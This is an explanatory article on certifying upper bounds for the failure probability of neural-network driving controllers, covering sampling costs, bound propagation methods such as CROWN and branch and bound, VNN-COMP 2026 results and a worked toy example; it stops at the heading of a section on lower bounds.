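# Certified upper bounds on the failure probability of self-driving cars with neural network controllers

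## Failure probability and the three kinds of number used to describe it

Some self-driving cars use a trained neural network, called a *learned controller* or driving policy, to turn what the car senses into steering, braking or acceleration. The controller's failure probability is the chance that the car ends up in a defined failure, such as a collision or a lane departure, in a situation picked at random from those it will meet. Engineers cannot determine this probability by inspecting the network, because its behaviour comes from trained weights rather than rules that an engineer wrote down. They can estimate it from test runs, or they can bound it, which means showing that it does not exceed some number. A *certified upper bound* is a bound that comes with a proof. The proof relies on neural network verifiers, which are programs that compute limits on a network's output over a whole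 range of inputs at once.

### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another along a highway, is a common test problem in this field. *OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification algorithm for neural network controllers, uses a version whose *state* is six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The network outputs the following car's acceleration. The car in front slows down, and the system fails if the gap drops below a safe distance at any of the next 55 time steps.

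In symbols, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it, the next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)),

where x_t is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings respond. The controller's output changes the state, and the changed state is the controller's next input. Hence the name *closed loop*: controller, vehicle and traffic act on one another over time.

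Other road users do things that no formula predicts, so the model must allow for them. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add to the equation a disturbance ε that can take any value in a given set at each step. In a driving model, ε could represent another driver's braking. Their condition for avoiding failure is that the system must not enter an unsafe state before the time limit, for any permitted starting state and any permitted disturbance.

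The condition is about the whole loop, which matters because a policy can pass a check on every single decision and still crash as small errors add up over a long drive. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks on a single decision from checks on a whole trajectory. For example, "With an obstacle straight ahead, the network never chooses to go forward" is a check on a single decision, and it needs no model of the vehicle.

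### Scenarios and the failure set

A *scenario*, written X, collects everything about a test drive that the controller does not decide. For O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, that means the weather, the starting positions and speeds of the other vehicles, and the way their drivers behave. The *scenario distribution* p fixes how likely each scenario is. If X really does contain all the randomness, the closed loop runs the same way every time for a given X, and each scenario either ends in failure or does not. The *failure set* S contains the ones that do, and the failure probability is

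μ = P(X ∈ S).

The boundary of S is partly a choice. O'Kelly and colleagues score each simulated drive by its smallest time to collision (roughly, the number of seconds left before impact if nobody reacted) and count the drive as dangerous if the score falls below a threshold. Changing the threshold changes S and therefore μ.

For example, suppose a cruise control scenario consists of just two numbers, the initial gap and how hard the car in front brakes. The possible scenarios then form a rectangle, S is a region in the corner where gaps are short and braking is hard, and μ is the probability that p assigns to S.

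This section uses a probability of failure because no one can prove that the car never fails. In the far corner of the rectangle, the gap is too short for any controller. O'Kelly and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. Other drivers can crash into any car, however well it drives, and "correct" driving is hard to define. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck has broken a rule but may have done the right thing. Finding individual failures is not enough either. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), on testing safety-critical software, gives the example of an aircraft terrain warning that sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The fault is real, but a single failing input does not show whether the failure *rate* is above or below the required limit.

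### Why rare failures are expensive to count

The obvious way to measure μ is to draw n scenarios from p, simulate each one, count the failures and divide by n. The first failure takes 1/μ runs on average, which is a million runs if μ is one in a million. Even after that many runs, there is a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

One failure says little about a rate, so the real cost is higher. Each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of μ(1−μ). What counts is the size of that variance next to the tiny number that the runs are meant to measure. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, therefore divide by μ² and get (1−μ)/μ, which for small μ is nearly 1/μ. Averaging over n runs divides this by n, and the square root is the typical error as a fraction of μ. To bring that fraction down to ε takes roughly

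n ≈ 1/(μ ε²)

runs, the figure that O'Kelly and colleagues give for plain simulation. With μ at one in a million and a typical error of 10%, that is a hundred million simulated drives. The formula has an awkward consequence: a car that is ten times safer costs ten times as much to test.

Testing on real roads is harder, because each run is a mile of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, starts from the death rate of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate that low to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without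 a human driver, about a thirtieth of the 8.8 billion needed.

### Three kinds of number

A *point estimate* is a best guess at μ, such as the number of failures divided by the number of runs. For plain simulation it is unbiased, which means that the estimates from many repetitions of the experiment average out to μ. Any one estimate may be far too high or too low. When failures are rare, it is usually too low. If μ is 1 in 10,000 and a team runs 1,000 simulations, then about nine times in ten it sees no failures and its estimate is zero.

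Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and reweights the results. This reduces the number of runs needed but produces the same kind of number. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the method's estimates are also unbiased, but that with few simulations it is hard to say how much confidence they deserve.

A *statistical upper confidence bound* is more cautious. It is a number computed from random samples by a procedure that yields a value at or above μ with a chosen confidence, usually 95%. The easiest case is the one in which nothing went wrong. If each run fails with probability μ, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−μ)^n. Find the μ at which that chance is down to 5%: any larger value would have made the clean record a surprise. Solving (1−μ)^n = 0.05 gives μ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05)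 is 2.996, the answer is very nearly

3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and said it was valid for n above 30. Claiming that a car's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 simulated drives without a failure. One failure among them raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to miles driven and find that 275 million miles without a death would support the claim that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers.

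Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries over 67.1 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, so the point estimate is 0.00 per million miles. The true rate is almost certainly above zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.045 per million miles, still well under Waymo's benchmark of 0.15 for human drivers there.

A confidence bound can go wrong in two ways. First, up to one in twenty teams that follow the procedure will, by bad luck, get a bound below the true μ, and they can't tell this from their data. (If a team tests many versions of its controller and reports only the one with the fewest failures, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.) Second, the bound depends on the amount of testing. After n runs without a failure it is 3/n however good the car is, so a perfect controller and a decent one can get the same bound.

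The *certified upper bound* involves no luck of the draw. Suppose someone has a set S′ of scenarios and a proof that every failure lies inside it. S′ may contain safe scenarios as well; it is an *outer approximation* of the failure set. Then

P(S) ≤ P(S) + P(S′ \ S) = P(S′),

because the safe scenarios in S′ can only add probability. That line is the whole of the argument from sets to probabilities, and the hard work lies in finding an S′ that is not much bigger than S.

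In the cruise control example, one can divide the rectangle into small cells and run a verifier on each to try to prove that every scenario in it keeps the safe distance. The verifier succeeds for most cells, and the remaining cells form S′. S′ contains every failure, because a cell with a failure in it has no valid safety proof. If p assigns a probability of 0.2% to S′, then μ is at most 0.002, but from this bound alone it could be anywhere down to zero. Sometimes one can also find an *inner* approximation, a set in which every scenario fails. Its probability is a lower bound on μ.

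### Soundness and tightness

A bound or method is *sound* if it accounts for every possible behaviour of the model it analyses. Soundness is a yes-or-no property, and a bound must have it to be certified. *Tightness* is a matter of degree. A tight bound is close to the true value, a loose one is far above it, and a *vacuous* one is too weak to be useful, such as an upper bound of 1, which is sound for any probability.

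The two properties conflict. Given a box of starting states, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns a box containing every state the system could reach one step later. The true set of next states is rarely a box, so the returned box usually includes states the car cannot reach. If some of those unreachable states are collisions, the proof of safety fails even though the car is safe, and in the cruise control example another harmless cell is added to S′ with its full probability. A method that simulated only the four corners of each cell would clear more cells and give a smaller number, but it would be unsound because states inside the cell might still lead to failure.

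Akinwande and colleagues say that the standard linear bounds are sound but may be too loose to certify a property on their own. The usual remedy is to split the difficult region into pieces and compute tighter bounds on each. Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case, and that the excess in the computed sets grows with the length of the drive, because each step starts from the overestimated set produced by the step before.

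### What every bound takes for granted

A proof about the closed loop is a proof about f, the model in the equation. *NNV* (2020), a paper on another verification tool, illustrates this with a cruise controller, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each that issues a command every tenth of a second. The car in front brakes hard, and the question is whether the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. The researchers had trained the network on a linear model of the car, and it does quite well with that model. With a nonlinear model, safety is markedly worse, even though the network's weights are the same. A claim that the network is safe must therefore name the model.

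The scenario distribution matters just as much. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the failure probability is "only meaningful insofar as" one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and human behaviour, and they learn theirs from recordings of highway traffic. But ordinary traffic data contain few crashes. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), an unbiased crash rate requires a simulator to match both how people normally drive and how often dangerous events occur, and a simulator can match the first without matching the second. Its method gives each simulated vehicle a probability of making various human errors, then scales those probabilities until the mix of crashes resembles the recorded one. This assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which the paper calls a simplification.

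An error in p directly affects a certified bound. If the scenarios in the leftover cells occur five times as often on real roads as p assumes, the bound of 0.002 should have been 0.01. Correcting p only requires recalculating the weights. S′ stays the same because whether a scenario ends in failure depends on the model and the controller, not on p.

Crash counts from real roads don't depend on a vehicle model, but they still depend on the distribution of driving conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its current cities get no appreciable snow, so its rates describe city streets without snow. In simulation, μ is usually a probability per scenario, and converting it to a rate per mile requires knowing how often the car meets such scenarios.

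Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to pursue. Li and colleagues hold that good test results are not enough where safety is at stake, and they use verifiers to prove guarantees over whole regions of states. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) compare proof, simulation and road testing in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*. They credit proof with covering every scenario in a properly built model, but rank its models as the least realistic of the three. Arief and colleagues treat the car as a black box and learn a failure set from simulated drives. They deliberately err on the safe side, so that a poor fit makes the bound too high rather than too low, but this depends on an assumption about the shape of the failure set. O'Kelly and colleagues consider formal verification infeasible for a complete driving system with deep-learning perception,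 so they sample instead, running the whole system in simulation and making rare crashes show up sooner.

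## How a verifier bounds what a driving network can output

To clear a cell of the cruise control rectangle, a verifier must determine which accelerations the network could command for any gap and speed in that cell. The usual method is *bound propagation*, which starts from the range of each input and computes bounds on the values in each layer in turn.

This works because a network's arithmetic is simple. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The most common is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weighted sum together with its ReLU is called a *neuron*.

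The following network is far too small to drive a car, but small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the gap x1 and the relative speed x2, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and its output y is the commanded acceleration:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first sum is z1 = x1 + x2, and the second is z2 = x1 − x2. The largest possible y is 2. Both terms of y are convex functions of the inputs, so y is convex too, and a convex function on a square is largest at a corner. The two corners with x1 = 1 give 2, and the two with x1 = −1 give 0. Real networks have negative weights between their layers, which usually make the output non-convex, so a verifier can't rely on checking only the corners to find its bound.

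### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a lowest and a highest value for every quantity. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it sets each input with a positive weight to the top of its range and each input with a negative weight to the bottom. It does the reverse to find the lowest value.

In the example, z1 is at most 1 + 1 = 2 and at least −1 − 1 = −2. The range of z2 is the same, since x1 − x2 is at most 1 − (−1) = 2 and at least −1 − 1 = −2. The ReLU turns the range [−2, 2] into [0, 2]. Adding two such ranges gives

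0 ≤ y ≤ 4.

The bound of 4 is sound but twice the true maximum. For z1 to reach 2, x2 must be 1, and for z2 to reach 2, x2 must be −1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two sums independently, so it includes the impossible case where both equal 2.

In deeper networks, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the error grows from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this effect in digit-recognition networks split across two graphics processors. To reduce communication, they used intervals instead of a tighter method for some of the ranges inside the network. With two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they were off by about 4 to 6, and with six layers by more than 700.

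### CROWN: lines in place of ranges

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds the network's output by a linear formula in the inputs. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need linear bounds, and CROWN encloses each of them between two straight lines.

The lines depend on the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input z. If l is zero or more, the output is simply z. If u is zero or less, the output is zero. In both cases a single line is exact, and the neuron is *stable*. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, where the ReLU's kink lies inside the range. The upper line then joins the two end points of the ReLU, (l, 0) and (u, u):

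ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line. The lower line goes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ az, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues choose the slope a that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. This area is made up of two triangles, one on each side of zero, with a total area of a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2. The total is linear in a, so it is smallest at an endpoint, which is a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

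In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The upper line is 2(z + 2)/4, which is z/2 + 1. Putting it in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2.

The next step is to substitute the inputs. Since z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1,

y ≤ x1 + 2.

The relative speed has cancelled out, which could not happen in interval arithmetic. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

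The formula is more useful than the number 3 because its bound depends on the gap, and a later calculation of the car's motion can use this dependence. At the shortest gap, x1 = −1, the acceleration is at most 1.

The lower bound is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic, which is the true minimum. Here u equals |l|, so the rule sets a = 1 and gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1, which can be as low as −2. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

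For a larger network, the verifier makes the same substitution many times, starting at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces a ReLU by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. This leaves a weighted sum of that layer's z values, each of which is a weighted sum of ReLUs one layer further back. The verifier repeats this until only the inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula largest.

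To draw the lines in a layer, the verifier needs l and u for every neuron in that layer. It finds them by starting at the first layer and running the whole procedure for each neuron in turn, as if that neuron were the output. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows as m²n³. Even so, in 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

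*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains the advantage of working backward from the output. A method that moves forward has to enclose each layer without regard to what later layers do with the result, and the errors accumulate, whereas a backward pass takes the later layers into account.

Lines can enclose other functions too. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, handles sigmoid and tanh units, convolutions, softmax, sines, cosines, products and quotients. The last four matter for driving because a vehicle model typically multiplies speed by the sine or cosine of the car's heading. The verifier can therefore bound the controller and the vehicle model together as one formula.

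### Optimised slopes

Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the area-based rule is only a sensible default. *α-CROWN* adjusts the slope of every unstable neuron by gradient steps to tighten the final bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. It can stop at any step, because every intermediate choice of slopes gives a sound bound.

With slopes a1 and a2, the lower bound in the example is y ≥ a1·z1 + a2·z2, and its smallest value over the square is minus twice the larger slope. The best choice is a1 = a2 = 0, which raises the bound from −2 to the exact minimum, 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because both ReLUs have positive weights, so it uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

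### Splitting the inputs

The upper line is loose because the range [−2, 2] is wide. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 narrows it.

On the right half, x1 runs from 0 to 1, so z1 and z2 each lie in [−1, 2]. The upper line is 2(z + 1)/3, and

y ≤ 2(z1 + z2 + 2)/3 = (4x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 8/3.

On the left half, x1 runs from −1 to 0, both sums lie in [−2, 1], and the upper line is (z + 2)/3. Hence

y ≤ (z1 + z2 + 4)/3 = (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.

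The bound for the whole square is the larger of the two, 8/3, down from 3. Cutting the right half again, at x1 = 1/2, brings it down to 12/5:

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | CROWN bound on y | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| 0 to 1/2 | −1 to 3/2 | 9/5 | 3/2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | −1/2 to 2 | 12/5 | 2 |

This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound on each piece, sets aside the pieces whose bound is good enough, and cuts the others again. To choose which input to cut, Li and colleagues multiply the absolute value of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, then pick the input with the largest product. In y ≤ x1 + 2, the coefficients of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0, so the rule chooses x1. Cutting at x2 = 0 instead would have left the bound at 8/3 on both halves.

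The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. This makes splitting the input ranges practical for a controller with a few inputs. The cruise control problem has six state variables, so cutting each range into ten makes a million pieces. Splitting every range is infeasible for a controller that takes a camera image, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once makes 2^3072 pieces.

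### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can instead split on the sign of a neuron's input, which removes the kink. In the example, if z1 is negative, ReLU(z1) is zero and y ≤ z2/2 + 1 ≤ 2. If z1 is zero or more, ReLU(z1) is z1, and the bound z1 + z2/2 + 1 can still reach 3, so that case needs a second split, on z2. If z2 is also zero or more, y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2. If z2 is negative, y = z1 ≤ 2. These three cases give the exact maximum of 2, while the bounds from splitting on x1 approach 2 but never reach it.

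Each case comes with a condition on the inputs, such as "z1 is negative", but a plain CROWN pass ignores it and maximises over the whole square. *β-CROWN* adds the condition to the formula. Suppose z1 and z2 are both negative and we need an upper bound on x1. The square alone allows x1 = 1. But −z1/2 and −z2/2 are positive in this case, so x1 is at most x1 − z1/2 − z2/2, which is exactly zero. Hence x1 ≤ 0. The multipliers, here one half each, are the β values, and the verifier optimises them together with the slopes by gradient steps.

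Earlier verifiers solved a separate linear program for each case. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced this slower kind of optimisation with bounds tightened by gradient steps on parallel hardware, and its verifier was up to five times faster than the best ones of the time. In an experiment in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), optimising β helped more than optimising the slopes, and optimising both worked best.

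### Exact solvers and why they can be slow

An exact solver finds the true maximum. One common approach gives each unstable ReLU a switch d that must be either 0 or 1, and writes r for the ReLU's output. Four inequalities,

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ud and r ≤ z − l(1 − d),

then leave r no choice but to equal ReLU(z). With d = 1 they give r = z, and with d = 0 they give r = 0. The solver searches over the settings of the switches, and for the example it would return 2. If d may also take values in between, no search is necessary, but the best upper limit on r that follows is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line again. CROWN is loose because it leaves the switches undecided.

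A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2^n on/off settings for them. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues reported that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to answer one question about a network with 300 neurons.

Better programming cannot remove the problem entirely, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. The proof, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace to the Reluplex paper, starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them.

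A small network can encode the puzzle. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For true-or-false inputs, the neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. A pair of neurons, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero forces x to be 0 or 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

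NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that year's contest, which included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools determined whether each puzzle had a solution. Two others found a solution to each of the 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove that any of the other 50 had no solution.

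### Proved, refuted and unknown

The user gives a verifier the network, a box of inputs, a property and a time limit. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN returns one of three answers. "True" means that every input in the box has the property, and "false" means that at least one does not. "Unknown" means only that the tool could not decide within the time limit.

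According to Li and colleagues, the tool first searches quickly for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it computes bounds without splitting, and it starts branch and bound only if those bounds are too loose.

The toy network can produce all three answers:

- **Is y always at most 1.5?** The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 2, so the property is refuted.
- **Is y always at most 2.5?** CROWN's first bound of 3 does not decide the question. After the cuts at 0 and 1/2, the bounds on the three remaining pieces are 4/3, 9/5 and 12/5, and the property is proved.
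- **Is y always at most 2?** It is, but a verifier that only cuts the range of x1 never proves it. If the last piece, next to x1 = 1, has width w, its bound is 2 + 2w/(2 + w), which is always slightly above 2. The time runs out and the answer is "unknown".

When the verifier checks closed-loop safety, both unknown and refuted cells stay in S′. The counterexample may be the only unsafe scenario in a refuted cell, so splitting the cell can let the verifier prove some of its parts safe, which removes them from S′.

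### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%). Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, and Agate, which combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85. α,β-CROWN, which has both linear bounds and splitting, proved all 139 that are true and refuted the other 47, with a limit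 of about two minutes per property. Some of these properties took days to check when researchers first posed them.

Several of the tests resemble driving. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 questions about an adaptive cruise controller. It also solved 20 of 21 questions about networks that generate a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead and then estimate the distance from the image. These networks have up to 68 million parameters (adjustable weights) but only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, because the network generates the image itself. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input range of a camera-based system, but the results apply to the real system only if the generated images resemble real ones. Results were weaker for road-sign recognition, where α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45 robustness properties and no tool proved any.

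The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these involved changes to only a few pixels. On two small vision transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that set, had removed the easy properties from it, but transformers are also harder to bound because they multiply and normalise quantities that all depend on the input. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The set contains few or no properties with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would probably go undetected.

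Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that standard tools must fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. They split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

Bounding a controller's output is only one step of a longer calculation. Shen and Chou alternate between bounding the controller's output with CROWN and using a model of the robot to compute the set of states it could reach next. Their tool computes these sets for systems with up to 72 state dimensions, fast enough to use while planning a robot's movements.

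A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier's code. Tools in the main track received more than a thousand penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, most because of one bug in Agate's output. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of questions whose counterexamples are designed to be hard to find.

In the cruise control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, each refuted 17, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. The rules allow this because computers round their arithmetic, and borderline cases can go either way. A counterexample that breaks a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not overturn a proof. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

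## The case for proof: adding up the scenarios that cannot be shown safe

The case for proof is strongest when the only randomness is in which scenario is drawn at the start. The failure probability is then at most the total probability of the scenarios that a verifier cannot prove safe.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) favours bounds that hold with certainty over confidence intervals where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in autonomous driving and flight. Verification can also save computation. Most sampling runs test scenarios in which the car is comfortably safe, whereas a verifier can prove a large region of such scenarios safe in one calculation and spend the rest of its time near the border between safe and unsafe.

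### From cells to a probability

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Cut the scenario space into box-shaped cells.
2. For one cell, compute bounds on the controller's action over every state in the cell.
3. Put those bounds into the vehicle model to get a set that contains every state the loop could reach at the next time step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time starting from the newest set, until the end of the test (the *horizon*).
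5. Label the cell safe if none of the sets contains a failure state. Label it unsafe if one of the sets consists entirely of failure states. Otherwise, label it unknown.
6. Do this for all cells, and add up the probabilities of those that are not safe.
7. If the total is too high, split the unknown cells and go back to step 2.

Li and colleagues give code for the third step and repeat it to reach longer horizons. If the scenario fixes how hard the car in front brakes, that value must be carried from step to step as an extra state variable that never changes. Otherwise, the verifier would have to allow for a car that brakes hard at one step and gently at the next, which no scenario contains.

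The labels give a bound on each side. Every scenario in an unsafe cell fails, because the true state always lies inside the computed set, and at some step that whole set is a failure. No scenario in a safe cell fails. Hence

P(unsafe cells) ≤ μ ≤ P(unsafe cells) + P(unknown cells) = 1 − P(safe cells).

The gap between the two bounds equals the total probability of the unknown cells, so we always know how loose the bounds are. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and each newly labelled cell either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. We can stop the calculation at any time and the bounds will still hold.

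Cells are boxes because the probability of a box is easy to compute. If the scenario variables are independent, a box's probability is the product of one probability per axis. Boetius and colleagues list other distributions that work, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from simple conditional ones. Correlated normal variables can be handled by writing them as weighted sums of independent normal variables and adding a layer that computes those sums to the front of the network.

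### The toy controller gets a failure probability

The toy network from the previous section has inputs x1 (the gap) and x2 (the relative speed), each between −1 and 1, and its output is the acceleration

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the car holds this acceleration for 2 seconds. That adds ½ · y · 2² = 2y metres to the distance it covers. The car has g metres to spare, and it fails if 2y exceeds g. Let g follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, let x1 and x2 be uniform on [−1, 1], and let all three be independent. (In a real car the spare gap would depend on the gap that the controller senses. Independence keeps the sums short.)

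Suppose a verifier has proved that y is at most c. A failure then requires g < 2c, which means that g lies at least 5 − c standard deviations below its mean. Writing Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, this gives

μ ≤ Φ(c − 5).

Interval arithmetic gave c = 4, so μ ≤ Φ(−1) = 0.16. CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, gave c = 3, so μ ≤ Φ(−2) = 0.023. CROWN's constant is enough to prove every scenario with a spare gap above 6 metres safe, and all the others stay in S′.

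Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gave c = 8/3 on the right half and c = 4/3 on the left. Each half has probability ½, so

μ ≤ ½ Φ(−2.33) + ½ Φ(−3.67) = ½ (0.0098) + ½ (0.0001) = 0.0050.

CROWN also produces a formula, y ≤ x1 + 2, and the constant 3 is only its largest value. If the verifier keeps the formula, the bound on μ is the average of Φ(x1 − 3) as x1 runs from −1 to 1. The function zΦ(z) + φ(z), where φ is the normal density, has derivative Φ(z). The average is therefore

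½ [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], taken from z = −4 to z = −2,

which is 0.0042. So keeping the formula helps slightly more than cutting the square in two and using constants. Doing both means averaging Φ over the formula (4x1 + 4)/3 on the right half and over (2x1 + 4)/3 on the left, and the result is 0.0013.

This example is small enough to compute the true failure probability as well. The output equals the largest of 2x1, x1 + |x2| and 0, and averaging Φ(y − 5) over the square gives 0.00011, or about one failure in 9,200 scenarios.

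| Bound on y | Bound on μ | Multiple of the true μ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals: y ≤ 4 | 0.16 | 1,500 |
| CROWN, constant: y ≤ 3 | 0.023 | 210 |
| CROWN, constants after one cut | 0.0050 | 46 |
| CROWN, formula: y ≤ x1 + 2 | 0.0042 | 39 |
| CROWN, formulas after one cut | 0.0013 | 12 |
| Exact output | 0.00011 | 1 |

### Why a little slack in the output costs so much

CROWN's constant of 3 is only 1.5 times the true maximum of 2, but the bound on μ is 210 times too high because two effects multiply.

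The tail of the gap distribution makes the bound on μ very sensitive to the bound on y. Each extra unit in the bound on y raises the critical gap by 2 metres, which is one standard deviation, and very short gaps are much rarer than slightly longer ones. With y ≤ 2 the bound on μ would be Φ(−3) = 0.00135. With y ≤ 3 it is 17 times as high, and with y ≤ 4 it rises by another factor of 7. If g were spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres instead, going from y ≤ 2 to y ≤ 3 would only raise the bound from 0.2 to 0.3.

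The factor is larger for safer cars. Suppose the car keeps more distance, so that the mean spare gap is 14 metres instead of 10. The same step from y ≤ 2 to y ≤ 3 then multiplies the bound by 110, because the failures lie further out in the tail, where the density climbs more steeply. This is a problem for anyone trying to certify very small probabilities. Still, the bound falls from 0.023 to 0.00003 with no extra computation.

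The other effect comes from using one number for a whole cell. Even the exact maximum, y ≤ 2, leaves the bound at 0.00135, which is 12 times the true value. The controller reaches an acceleration of 2 only when x1 is 1, but a constant bound applies that value to every scenario in the cell. CROWN's formulas follow how the output varies across scenarios, so after a single cut they give 0.0013, slightly better than an exact solver that returns only the maximum.

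More cuts reduce both effects. Cutting again at x1 = 1/2 lowers the bound from 0.0013 to 0.00052, with three CROWN calculations in total. Supporting the same bound by sampling would take about 5,800 simulated drives without a failure, and this car would complete that many without failing only about half the time.

Cutting x1 into ever thinner slices lowers the bound to 0.00019 but no further, because CROWN uses the worst value of x2 on each slice. Only cuts along x2 can close the remaining gap.

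### The lower bound

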